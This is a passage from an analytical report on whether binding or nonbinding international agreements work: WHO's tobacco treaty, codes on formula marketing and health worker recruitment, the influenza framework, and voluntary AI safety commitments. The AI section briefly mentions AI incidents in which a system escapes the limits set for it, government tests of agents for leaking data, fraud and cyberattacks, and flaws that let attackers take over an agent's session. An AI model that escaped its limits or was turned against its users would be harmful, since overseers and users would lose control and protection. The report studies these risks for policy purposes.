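Results differed widely by national income and region, which the global average does not show. By 2013, the average adult in high-income countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. Consumption was also lower than forecast in Europe and higher in Asia. The trend analysis also found a faster fall in Europe.

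One explanation is that tobacco companies responded to stricter laws in rich countries by marketing harder in poorer ones. If so, the treaty could have shifted some smoking to poorer countries without reducing the total by much. *Where to next* (2025), from Hoffman's research group, the Global Strategy Lab, repeats this explanation, but the 2019 study did not test it. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable in Asia, are at least as plausible a cause. Europe's improvement may be due in large part to the European Union, which required strict tobacco laws from countries that wanted to join and could refuse them membership. WHO has no comparable reward to offer countries that adopt such laws.

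### Do the policies themselves reduce smoking?

A treaty could cause many new laws and still have no effect on health if the laws did not work. There is little disagreement that tobacco control laws do work. Hoffman told YFile, York University's news service, that smoke-free areas, tobacco taxes and plain packaging are all proven to be effective.

Gravely and colleagues compared the number of policies each country raised to the top level between 2007 and 2014 with the change in its smoking rate between 2005 and 2015. The average rate fell from 24.7% to 22.2%. Each policy raised to the top level was associated with an additional fall of 0.94 percentage points, after adjusting for region, income and treaty membership, though the confidence interval was wide (0.13 to 1.76). Relative to each country's starting rate, the fall was 3.2% per policy and was no longer statistically significant.

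Other researchers have combined each country's MPOWER scores into one composite score, which also counts partial progress. *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies* summarises an analysis in which each extra point was associated with a fall of 0.2 percentage points in adult smoking. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* describes another, in which the fall was about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points in countries that already had strong tobacco control. Countries that started with weak tobacco control and high smoking rates seemed to struggle to reduce smoking even as their scores improved.

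None of these results proves that the policies caused the falls in smoking. A country where smoking is already declining has fewer smokers to vote against a ban, so the decline may help to produce the law. Scores based on laws may also be a poor measure of enforcement, which could be why better scores were linked to smaller falls in countries with weak institutions. But studies of individual policies within countries also suggest that they reduce smoking, and it would be surprising if higher prices and limits on indoor smoking had no effect.

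### Objections to the null result

The most detailed challenge to Hoffman and colleagues is *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024). It also uses interrupted time series analysis, but on different data. Paraje and colleagues studied smokers under 25, who respond more to new policies than people with decades of addiction, and people aged 45 to 59, an age range in which many smokers quit. They excluded China from the global result and compared the ten years before each country ratified with the ten years after.

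Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million (15.5%) fewer smokers under 25 than expected from the earlier trend, with a confidence interval of 0.4 million to 47.6 million. About 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 had also quit. Where governments had raised the tax share of the cigarette price by at least 10 percentage points, the youth smoking rate fell about three times as much as elsewhere.

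They criticise the earlier study for using 2003 as the starting point when most countries ratified later, but Hoffman and colleagues had also tried each country's own date and found the same thing. Their objection to using data from as far back as 1970 is more serious. In the trend Hoffman and colleagues fitted, global consumption was rising by about 22 cigarettes per adult a year in the early 1970s and falling by about 31 a year by 2003. If that trend continued, consumption would be falling by about 48 a year by 2013. The treaty would therefore have shown a benefit only if consumption fell even faster than the trend predicted. If the decline would have levelled off without the treaty, the method would have hidden a real improvement.

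The later study also has serious weaknesses. It relies on modelled estimates that fill in missing years and smooth the results, which Hoffman and colleagues had tried to avoid. Paraje and colleagues did get similar results when they used only countries with many surveys. The study leaves out China, which has about a third of the world's smokers. The researchers justify this by saying that China's market is unusual because state-owned companies sell most of the tobacco. But China is a party to the treaty, and smoking among its young people rose after it ratified.

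The two studies also disagree about where the treaty worked. Hoffman and colleagues found better results than predicted in rich countries and worse results in poorer ones. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvement in low-income countries, while the fall in youth smoking slowed in high-income countries. Youth smoking and total cigarette sales can move differently, but these opposite patterns suggest that at least one method is measuring something other than the treaty's effect.

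Comparing members with non-members avoids some of these problems. *The effect of WHO FCTC ratification and the implementation of MPOWER measures* (2025), a conference abstract, does this with synthetic control groups. The method takes a weighted average of several countries that never ratified, with weights chosen so that the average's past smoking trend matches that of the ratifying countries. The average's later trend is used to estimate what would have happened without ratification. By this estimate, if the ratifying countries had not ratified, they would have had 19% more smokers aged 25 or under after ten years, or about 23 million people.

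This design better separates the treaty's effect from worldwide trends, and its estimate is close to that of Paraje and colleagues. But nearly every country ratified the treaty, so the result depends heavily on the few that did not, such as Indonesia and the United States. The abstract also gives no margin of error. The treaty may have changed attitudes and industry behaviour in countries that stayed out, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

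Hiilamo and Glantz object that Hoffman and colleagues did not account for the delay between ratifying a treaty and changing policy. A country that joined in 2005 had until 2010 to ban advertising, and the study's data ended in 2015. Hoffman and colleagues accept that ten years may have been too short.

### Why a real effect could go unseen

The treaty can lead more countries to pass laws, and those laws can reduce smoking, without a visible change in the global trend. Its effect through laws is roughly the extra adoption it causes multiplied by the effect of each policy. Suppose it raises the share of countries with a policy from 40% to 50%, and the policy cuts smoking by 5%. If the countries are of equal size, average smoking falls by 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. A drop that small would be hard to detect because consumption changes every year for many other reasons.

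Gravely and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the treaty's effect on smoking. Countries in the treaty gained an average of 0.43 more policies than countries outside it, and each additional policy was associated with a fall of 0.94 percentage points in the smoking rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 percentage points, about a sixth of the fall between 2005 and 2015. That would lower a smoking rate of 24.7% to 24.3%, a 1.6% reduction in the number of smokers.

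Both analyses by Hoffman and colleagues were too imprecise to detect a 1.6% cut in smoking. If the average adult smokes 1,500 cigarettes a year, that cut is 24 cigarettes. In the forecast, the gap had to exceed 364 cigarettes, almost a quarter of the total, to fall outside the margin of error. In the trend analysis, the cut would speed up the fall by 2.4 cigarettes a year if spread over ten years, but the margin of error was about 25 in either direction.

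The larger reduction that Paraje and colleagues estimated, 24 million fewer young smokers, would have been almost as hard to detect, because it is about 2% of the world's 1.1 billion smokers. Both studies could therefore be right about the global total, although they would still disagree about rich and poor countries.

So the null result is good evidence against the idea that the treaty transformed smoking worldwide, but we can't tell from it whether the treaty had a modest effect or none. The difference matters for health, because if 1.6% of the world's smokers had quit or never started, that would be about 18 million people, and smoking kills more than half of long-term smokers.

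Both inputs to this calculation could be too high. The difference in adoption may partly reflect which countries chose to join the treaty, and the estimated effect of each policy may include declines in smoking that would have happened anyway. But the calculation leaves out any effect the treaty had on smoking by changing public attitudes, so the true figure could be higher.

A treaty like this has room to improve on tobacco taxes. By 2025, 110 countries required picture warnings, but only a fifth of countries had taxes at WHO's top level in 2018. High taxes also seem to reduce smoking more than the other policies do, so each extra country that adopted them would probably reduce smoking more than one that adopted another policy.

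### Interference by the tobacco industry

Tobacco companies try to stop governments from adopting policies and to weaken the ones they do adopt. Hiilamo and Glantz describe how companies have paid for research on the economic benefits of tobacco, argued that tax rises encourage smuggling, and promoted ventilation as an alternative to smoking bans. Companies have also challenged warning labels in court. When taxes go up, they sometimes raise the price of premium brands by more than the tax increase and hold down the price of the cheapest ones, so smokers with little money have less reason to quit.

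Geoffrey Fong, a co-author of the study by Gravely and colleagues, called industry influence an important cause of weak implementation, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, in Cancer Research UK's *global smoking rates have fallen since introduction of international tobacco control strategy* (2017). This problem differs from a state's general lack of capacity or will, because a health ministry may want to carry out the treaty and have the staff to do it, but lose the argument to a finance or agriculture ministry that the industry has lobbied.

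Article 5.3 is meant to prevent this. It requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests, for example by disclosing meetings with companies or limiting officials' contact with them. Implementation has been weak. In 2025, 44% of reporting parties told the WHO FCTC Secretariat that they had measures to limit unnecessary contact, and only a quarter described significant recent progress. Brazil, South Korea and a few others had adopted codes of conduct or internal guidance for officials.

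More than half of the reporting parties, 66 of 129, named interference by the tobacco industry and its allies as a barrier, and 33 considered it their main one. More parties named a lack of staff (88) or money (87). Interference is probably more widespread than reported, because a government that works closely with tobacco companies is unlikely to call this interference, and 54 parties sent no report.

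Industry money has also funded some participants in the debate over whether the treaty works. In *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, a published reply to Hoffman and colleagues, Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019) largely accepted the null result and argued for more emphasis on "harm reduction", which generally means moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. All three worked for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which had received $80 million a year from the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. The foundation's rules barred the company from influencing its work, and Yach had helped to develop the treaty while at WHO. Their argument might still be right, but readers should know about the funding.

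Article 5.3 is hardest to apply where the state owns the tobacco industry. China's government is bound by the treaty but also earns money from cigarettes, so an effective smoking policy would reduce its own companies' sales. Paraje and colleagues estimate that the share of people under 25 in China who smoked rose from 10.7% in the year the country ratified the treaty to 13.1% ten years later.

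## Do WHO's nonbinding codes do worse than its binding rules?

WHO's nonbinding codes do worse than its binding rules at getting states to submit reports, but it is unclear whether they do worse at changing behaviour. Three of them work in different ways. One restricts the marketing of infant formula, one discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers in countries that are short of them, and one trades samples of influenza virus for vaccines and money.

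### The code on marketing breast-milk substitutes

The World Health Assembly adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes, according to the *Breastfeeding Advocacy Toolkit* from the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns against the marketing of formula. Only the United States voted against the Code. WHO had drafted the text both as a binding regulation and as a recommendation, and governments chose the recommendation, partly to win wider support.

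The code aims to end all promotion of formula, feeding bottles and teats, both to the public and through the health system. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Breastfeeding and the International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* lists common violations, including free samples for mothers, price cuts, free supplies for hospitals and sponsorship of health workers' meetings.

The Assembly has repeatedly asked governments to write these rules into national law. WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF and IBFAN track progress by scoring each country's laws out of 100. The table shows where countries stood in March 2024, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024).

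| How closely the law matches the code | Score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially | 75 or more | 33 |
| Moderately | 50 to under 75 | 40 |
| Some provisions | Under 50 | 73 |
| No legal measures | None | 48 |

In total, 146 countries had some kind of law. The Indian magazine Down To Earth gives earlier totals of 103 in 2011 and 135 in the next full count, published in 2016. Some of the recent growth comes from better record-keeping. Singapore moved out of the bottom group in 2024 because reviewers noticed rules it had amended in 2019. WHO reports that a few countries in the Western Pacific have since identified older laws too.

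Strong laws have spread slowly. Devex's *WHO sounds alarm on unethical aggressive formula milk marketing* put the number of countries with laws substantially aligned with the code at 25 in 2022. The number has since risen to 33 under the same scoring method, but that is still only 17% of countries, more than four decades after the Assembly adopted the code.

Most laws are weakest on marketing through the health system. While 115 countries ban promotions such as special offers where formula is sold, only 34 fully ban gifts to health workers and only 22 ban companies from sponsoring health workers' meetings. Many laws are also vague about enforcement. Among countries with a law, 64% define penalties, but only 18% specify how officials should decide on and impose them, and only 24% set out how to monitor companies.

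Companies still market formula in ways the code forbids. WHO and UNICEF commissioned a study, published in 2022, of more than 8,500 women and 300 health professionals in eight countries. More than half of the parents and pregnant women had encountered formula marketing. Companies also gave health workers free samples, gifts and commission on sales (Taipei Times, 2022). The industry's association replied that its members obeyed the laws of the countries they worked in.

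That reply may well be accurate, since most national laws have gaps. But under the code, companies should also follow its principles whatever governments do, and many evidently have not. Where no national law backs the code, companies that break it may be embarrassed but face no penalty.

Much of the marketing has moved online. PAHO (2026) reports that monitoring in the Americas found potential violations on social media and websites, and a researcher it quotes estimates that more than 80% of formula advertising is digital. Fewer than 20% of countries explicitly ban digital promotion, according to the Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*. The Assembly has since extended the code to digital marketing, but the extension, like the original text, has legal force only where governments legislate.

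The effect on breastfeeding is harder to judge. *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), from the maternal and child health partnership PMNCH, reports that an average of 54% of infants are exclusively breastfed in countries whose laws closely match the code, compared with 24% in countries with no law. WHO and UNICEF found a similar gap between countries whose laws spell out monitoring and enforcement (53%) and those whose laws do not (27%).

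These gaps are much too large for the laws alone to have caused. Laws closely aligned with the code are most common in Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia, where many families cannot easily afford formula. Governments that pass strong laws may also do more to support breastfeeding in other ways. PMNCH cites a review that pooled 16 studies and found a 58% increase in exclusive breastfeeding with counselling, but for the code it gives only the difference in averages. A better test would track breastfeeding in each country before and after its law changed.

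Sales figures don't settle the question either. Devex reports that formula sales more than doubled over two decades while breastfeeding rates also rose. Sales might have grown faster without the code.

### The code on recruiting health workers

Governments took six years to negotiate the WHO Global Code of Practice on the International Recruitment of Health Personnel, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2010. It discourages countries from actively recruiting health workers from developing countries with critical shortages. It also asks countries to train enough staff of their own, treat migrant health workers fairly and help the countries they come from.

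WHO's list of countries with the most serious health worker shortages had 55 members in 2023. Under the code, a rich country can recruit from these countries if the two governments have an agreement and the rich country also provides technical and financial help. The Center for Global Development's *Amendments to the Code Regulating Health Worker Mobility Were Adopted* explains that many people misread the code as banning all recruitment from them.

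States report on their own progress every three years, and an expert group reviews the code about every five years. WHO's *Health and care workforce* (2025) gives the number of states, out of 194, that took part in each round.

| Reporting round | States that had named a responsible authority | States that sent a report |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 85 | 56 |
| 2015–2016 | 117 | 74 |
| 2018–2019 | 122 | 80 |
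| 2021–2022 | 157 | 80 |
| 2024–2025 (to September 2024) | 173 | 86 |

By December 2024, 90 states had reported in the latest round. Nearly every state has now named an authority, but only about half of those authorities send a report. The states that report also change from round to round. Of the 80 that reported in the fourth round, 28 had not reported in the fifth by September 2024, while 34 others had joined or returned. Reporting is lowest among the countries the code is meant to protect, with only 16 of the 55 on the shortage list sending a report.

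Some governments did change their rules. Thirty-six told WHO they had laws or policies in line with the code. Germany banned active recruitment from countries on the list, and the United Kingdom wrote a national code and keeps a register of recruitment firms that follow it.

There is less evidence that recruitment itself changed. Jennifer Edge and Steven Hoffman surveyed 42 officials and other experts in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Empirical impact evaluation of the WHO Global Code of Practice* (2013). Of these, 93% said the code had led to no specific change in their work, and 86% saw no meaningful effect on their country's policies or practices. The survey was small and took place soon after the code's adoption, so it is weak evidence about later effects.

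The expert group's interim review, which WHO published with its 2025 report, covers a longer period. It credits the code with better data and more agreements between governments, but finds that health workers are still migrating in large and growing numbers, even where countries have changed their policies. In the years around the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of foreign-trained doctors and nurses rose by as much as 57% in some rich countries. About 72,000 doctors and 164,000 nurses from countries on the shortage list were working in 79 destination countries.

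One reason is that most health workers from these countries apply directly to foreign employers or colleges. A government can stop sending recruiters to Ghana, simplify its visa and licensing rules, and hire just as many Ghanaian nurses as before. It would comply with the request not to recruit actively, but Ghana's hospitals would be no better off.

Migration figures are also an incomplete measure of success because the code does not seek to stop people from moving. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that favours more migration, points out that trained nurses in Ghana are underemployed at home while foreign employers hesitate to hire them. A fairer test is whether the countries losing staff receive help in return. The expert group could not calculate how much help these countries received, but found that agreements between governments had not brought proportionate benefits to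 their health systems.

The final review was blunter and concluded that the code is not working, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Countries Call for Enforcement of Code on International Recruitment of Health Workers* reports that Barbados had called for a binding framework at the 2025 Assembly. In May 2026, governments adopted amendments that extended the code to care workers and emergencies and strongly encouraged recruiting countries to invest in the places their staff come from, but the code remained voluntary.

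The Center for Global Development says such encouragement may achieve little because rich countries can mostly attract the staff they need without paying for anything in return. It adds that the countries losing staff have often signed agreements with vague promises and no way to track them.

### The influenza framework

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the Assembly adopted in 2011, grew out of a dispute over H5N1 bird flu and gives each side something it wants from the other. WHO relies on national laboratories to send it samples of new influenza viruses, which it passes on so that researchers can assess the risk and companies can develop vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford or obtain.

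The framework does not bind states. It works through standard contracts:

1. A national laboratory finds an influenza virus that could cause a pandemic and sends a sample to WHO's network of laboratories. A first standard contract sets the terms on which laboratories in the network share it.
2. Laboratories in the network study the virus and prepare safer versions that manufacturers can use to make vaccines.
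3. A company that wants the material signs a second contract, with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its vaccine output during a pandemic, reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
4. Companies that use the network also pay WHO an annual contribution, whether or not there is a pandemic.

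The framework set total annual contributions at half the network's running costs, or about $28 million. WHO spends most of the money on preparing for a pandemic, including laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries, and keeps some in reserve for responding to one.

By the end of the 2010s, WHO estimated that the contracts had secured more than 400 million doses of vaccine and 10 million courses of antiviral drugs for a future pandemic. The vaccine would cover about 5% of the world's population at one dose each. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO had to ask for donations after the virus had begun to spread. It delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but many of the doses arrived after the worst had passed.

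Companies sign because they need something WHO's network has. A manufacturer that refuses may lose time at the start of a pandemic, when a few weeks are worth a lot of money. Once a manufacturer signs, WHO can take a dispute with it to arbitration, which WHO cannot do with a state that breaks the IHR. A framework that does not bind governments has therefore given WHO firmer legal claims against companies than its binding rules give it against states.

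These claims are untested, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. The influenza contracts did not cover COVID-19, but that pandemic suggests how they could fail. In March 2021, India held back exports of vaccines made by the Serum Institute of India, which was supplying the international scheme for sharing vaccines with poorer countries. An influenza contract binds the manufacturer, but the government of the country where the vaccine is made could still block its export.

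Technology is also weakening WHO's bargaining position. Companies can now begin developing some vaccines without a physical sample of the virus, using a genetic sequence that laboratories often publish online. The contracts apply when a company receives the physical material, so a company that needs only the sequence has less reason to sign. Governments still copied the basic design in the 2025 Pandemic Agreement. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving WHO access to a target of 20% of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it donated.

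### How the binding and nonbinding instruments compare

| Instrument | Binds states? | What states or companies have done | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Yes | 99% of states report on their capacities | States answered 61% of verification requests on time in 2025 |
| Tobacco treaty | Yes | 70% of parties reported in 2025 | A fifth of countries had top-level taxes in 2018 |
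| Breast-milk substitutes code | No | 75% of countries have some law | 17% have a law that closely matches the code |
| Health worker recruitment code | No | 44% of states had reported by September 2024 | Migration from countries with shortages continues |
| Influenza framework | No, but its contracts bind companies | Companies have promised more than 400 million doses | No pandemic has tested the promises |

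The binding instruments do better most clearly in routine reporting. WHO attributes this to compulsory reporting requirements and to dedicated money and staff, which the recruitment code lacks, so a well-funded nonbinding code might do nearly as well. The IHR's 99% reporting rate also covers reports in which states grade their own preparedness, which is much easier than telling WHO about an outbreak that could reduce their trade.

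The best comparison is between the tobacco treaty and the code on breast-milk substitutes, since both restrict marketing by a wealthy industry. In 2018 and 2019, 51% of countries banned tobacco advertising at the point of sale. In 2024, 59% banned promotional devices for breast-milk substitutes at the point of sale. The two measures differ, but this evidence suggests that a nonbinding code can lead to as many national laws as a treaty.

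The code took much longer to do so, however. It was 43 years old by 2024, while the tobacco treaty had been in force for less than 15 years when researchers counted its laws. The treaty's binding form could explain the difference, but tobacco control had other advantages. Smoking kills on a far larger scale, and it is easier to pass a law against advertising cigarettes, which nobody needs, than one against advertising formula, which some babies do need.

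### When soft law is the better choice

States also use binding and nonbinding agreements for different kinds of problems, so comparing their raw results can be misleading. Suppose legal form makes no difference, and states carry out 90% of an agreement's provisions on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. If four out of five treaties address easy problems and four out of five codes address hard ones, treaties will average 80% and codes 50%, only because the treaties cover easier problems.

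Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain why states might choose this way in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They treat "hard" and "soft" as a matter of degree. An agreement is harder the more it creates legal duties, the more precise those duties are, and the more authority it gives a third party to interpret and apply them. By this standard, the IHR are hard because they impose legal duties with 24-hour deadlines, but soft because they give third parties little authority to judge a breach.

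Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes promises more credible, which matters most when a state could gain a lot by cheating and the cheating would be hard to detect. But hard law takes longer to negotiate and restricts governments more. Soft law is preferable when states are unsure what an agreement will lead to, when they guard their sovereignty closely in the area concerned, or when their interests differ so much that negotiating a binding deal would take years or fail. Soft law also lets states learn from experience and adopt firmer rules later.

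The recruitment code fits this account well. Countries that lose health workers and countries that hire them want different things, and even a voluntary text took six years to negotiate. The realistic alternative in 2010 was probably a much weaker treaty or no agreement, so the code's poor results don't show that governments were wrong to make it voluntary.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments may accept an ambitious text because it does not bind them, as they did with the code on breast-milk substitutes, which seeks to end all promotion of these products. Such a text will show low compliance even if it changes behavior more than a modest treaty would. Abbott and Snidal support their argument with theory and examples, but do not measure which form works better.

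### Does enforcement matter more than legal form?

The broadest evidence on what makes treaties work comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The review gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties quantitatively and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Steven Hoffman also led the 2019 study that found no effect of the tobacco treaty on global smoking.

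Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make those other treaties more effective.

If that is right, legal form may matter less than whether anybody can penalize violations. The IHR and the tobacco treaty are binding but have no penalties, so one would not expect them to do much better than a well-run code. The part of the influenza framework that matters most for vaccine supply, its contracts with manufacturers, is enforceable.

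But the finding on enforcement is a correlation. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, or when complying benefits them anyway, as it often does in trade. Relatively few treaties outside trade and finance have strong enforcement, so there are few cases for estimating its effect on other kinds of treaty, such as a health treaty.

Some treaties also do better than the average. Scientists widely credit the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 environmental treaty, with saving the ozone layer. It restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which fits the review's point about enforcement, but its success doesn't fit the review's gloomy result for environmental treaties as a group. And as the tobacco studies showed, a treaty can have a modest effect that the available data are too imprecise to detect.

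The review also compared treaties with each other or with having no treaty, not with nonbinding codes. It found that successful treaties seem to work mainly by persuading governments and spreading norms, with less evidence that they work through slower legal processes. A nonbinding code can also persuade governments and spread norms.

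## What have nonbinding AI agreements achieved so far?

Nonbinding agreements have prompted many leading AI developers to publish safety policies and have brought governments together to test models. There is much less evidence that they made a company do something burdensome that it did not already intend to do. The promise with the clearest result, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, had a deadline, while the declarations that leaders signed in autumn 2026 do not.

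These agreements mainly concern frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. Several also cover AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes serious harm, or escapes or nearly escapes the limits set for it.

### What the existing bodies do

Two groups of experts assess the science for governments. The older one writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute to it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both editions review what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but neither recommends policies. Time magazine reported that the United States backed the first edition but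 declined to back the second.

The other group is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel presented a preliminary report in July, which warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In November it published a brief on helping countries test AI systems in their own languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited that brief at a summit, so the panel's work does reach political leaders. Either group's findings are harder to connect to a particular government decision.

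At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to set up a network of government AI institutes to handle testing. The UK government said in a press release from the summit that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

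In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies started the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has run a questionnaire that organisations can use to report how they apply the code. Its seven sections cover subjects such as finding risks, securing systems and handling incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

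The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the answers that 20 organisations had filed by then. These organisations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seven Japanese companies and a South Korean school, but not Amazon, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. The framework therefore missed some of the most important developers, and the total of 20 overstates its coverage because several of the organisations do not develop frontier models.

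The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI. The meeting broadened participation, but it could not settle much about frontier models in two days, with subjects ranging from human rights to computing capacity.

Later that month, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela among the founders, alongside 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI, which is much broader than safety. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation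 Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The treaty gives it a firmer legal foundation than the other bodies have, but being founded by treaty does not by itself oblige members to test models or report incidents.

### What joint testing has produced

The network of AI institutes has published results from three joint exercises, and it learned mostly about how to test AI. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the model's score.

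In the second exercise, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The institutes used AI models to grade the answers and found that people had to check the grading. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested whether AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks, would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

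These findings are useful because governments cannot agree on how dangerous a model is until they can tell whether results differ because of the models or because of the tests. Suppose one institute reports that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 40%. If the second institute gave the model twice as many attempts, the two results may reflect the same ability. But in the first two exercises the institutes tested models that were already on the market, so the results could not have delayed a release.

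Individual institutes have had a more direct effect through voluntary arrangements with companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

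This is the clearest case of voluntary cooperation changing what a company did, but it only required coordination, since OpenAI had good reason to want its product fixed. Cooperation is harder when a test gives a company a reason to delay a profitable model, and there is little public evidence of how companies respond in that situation.

### Did companies keep their promises?

The largest audit of a voluntary AI agreement covers the commitments the White House obtained from 16 companies in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024. The companies made eight promises, including to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and report publicly on what their systems can do.

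In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54%, so the low average reflects the 11 companies that disclosed nothing on the subject.

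The audit could give credit only for what companies disclosed, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The audit could also overrate a company that described good practices but did not follow them. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that outsiders can verify, which would help with both problems.

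The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they specified a document and a deadline. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable and describe how the company would keep them below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

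By March 2025, 12 companies had published such a policy, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. That is equivalent to 60% of the 20 signatories. But this is a small-scale example of the selection effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies before the summit. The promise can therefore have produced at most nine new ones.

Most of the nine frameworks appeared within a few weeks of the deadline, including those from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in February 2025, so the deadline probably influenced the timing. But the European Union was also drafting a code of practice under which it would ask developers for much the same document, so companies may have been preparing for European law as well as keeping a promise.

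xAI shows how a company can meet a deadline without finishing the work. In February 2025 it published a draft and said that it would release a revised version within three months. That version came out in August, about three months late. No body had the job of asking xAI where it was.

The frameworks are also incomplete. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks included a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or a capability level at which it would pause development.

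Three of the four authors had links to SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management. A scheme modelled on older industries will also give a young one low scores, because it lacks their data. Nuclear engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable data on frontier models. Still, the Seoul text called for thresholds, so the companies fell short of their own standard by not setting clear ones.

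### Published documents and changed conduct

Publishing a framework is a form of implementation. Evidence of effectiveness would be a company that acted differently because of its promise.

Some companies have taken costly steps under their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger safeguards against its use in making weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's policy. OpenAI took similar steps with ChatGPT Agent two months later. But both companies had written their policies in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so these steps are evidence that a company's own framework can affect its conduct, not that an international commitment did.

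Companies also seem to have fallen short in some cases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document about it until some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. The commitments require companies to be open about how they assess risks, but they set no deadline and allow exceptions for sensitive commercial information. No one had authority to interpret the text, so the dispute ended unresolved.

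Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, as Time magazine reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both changes fit the argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that deeper promises need stronger enforcement. A company that pauses alone loses customers to those that carry on, so competition makes the promise to pause the hardest to keep.

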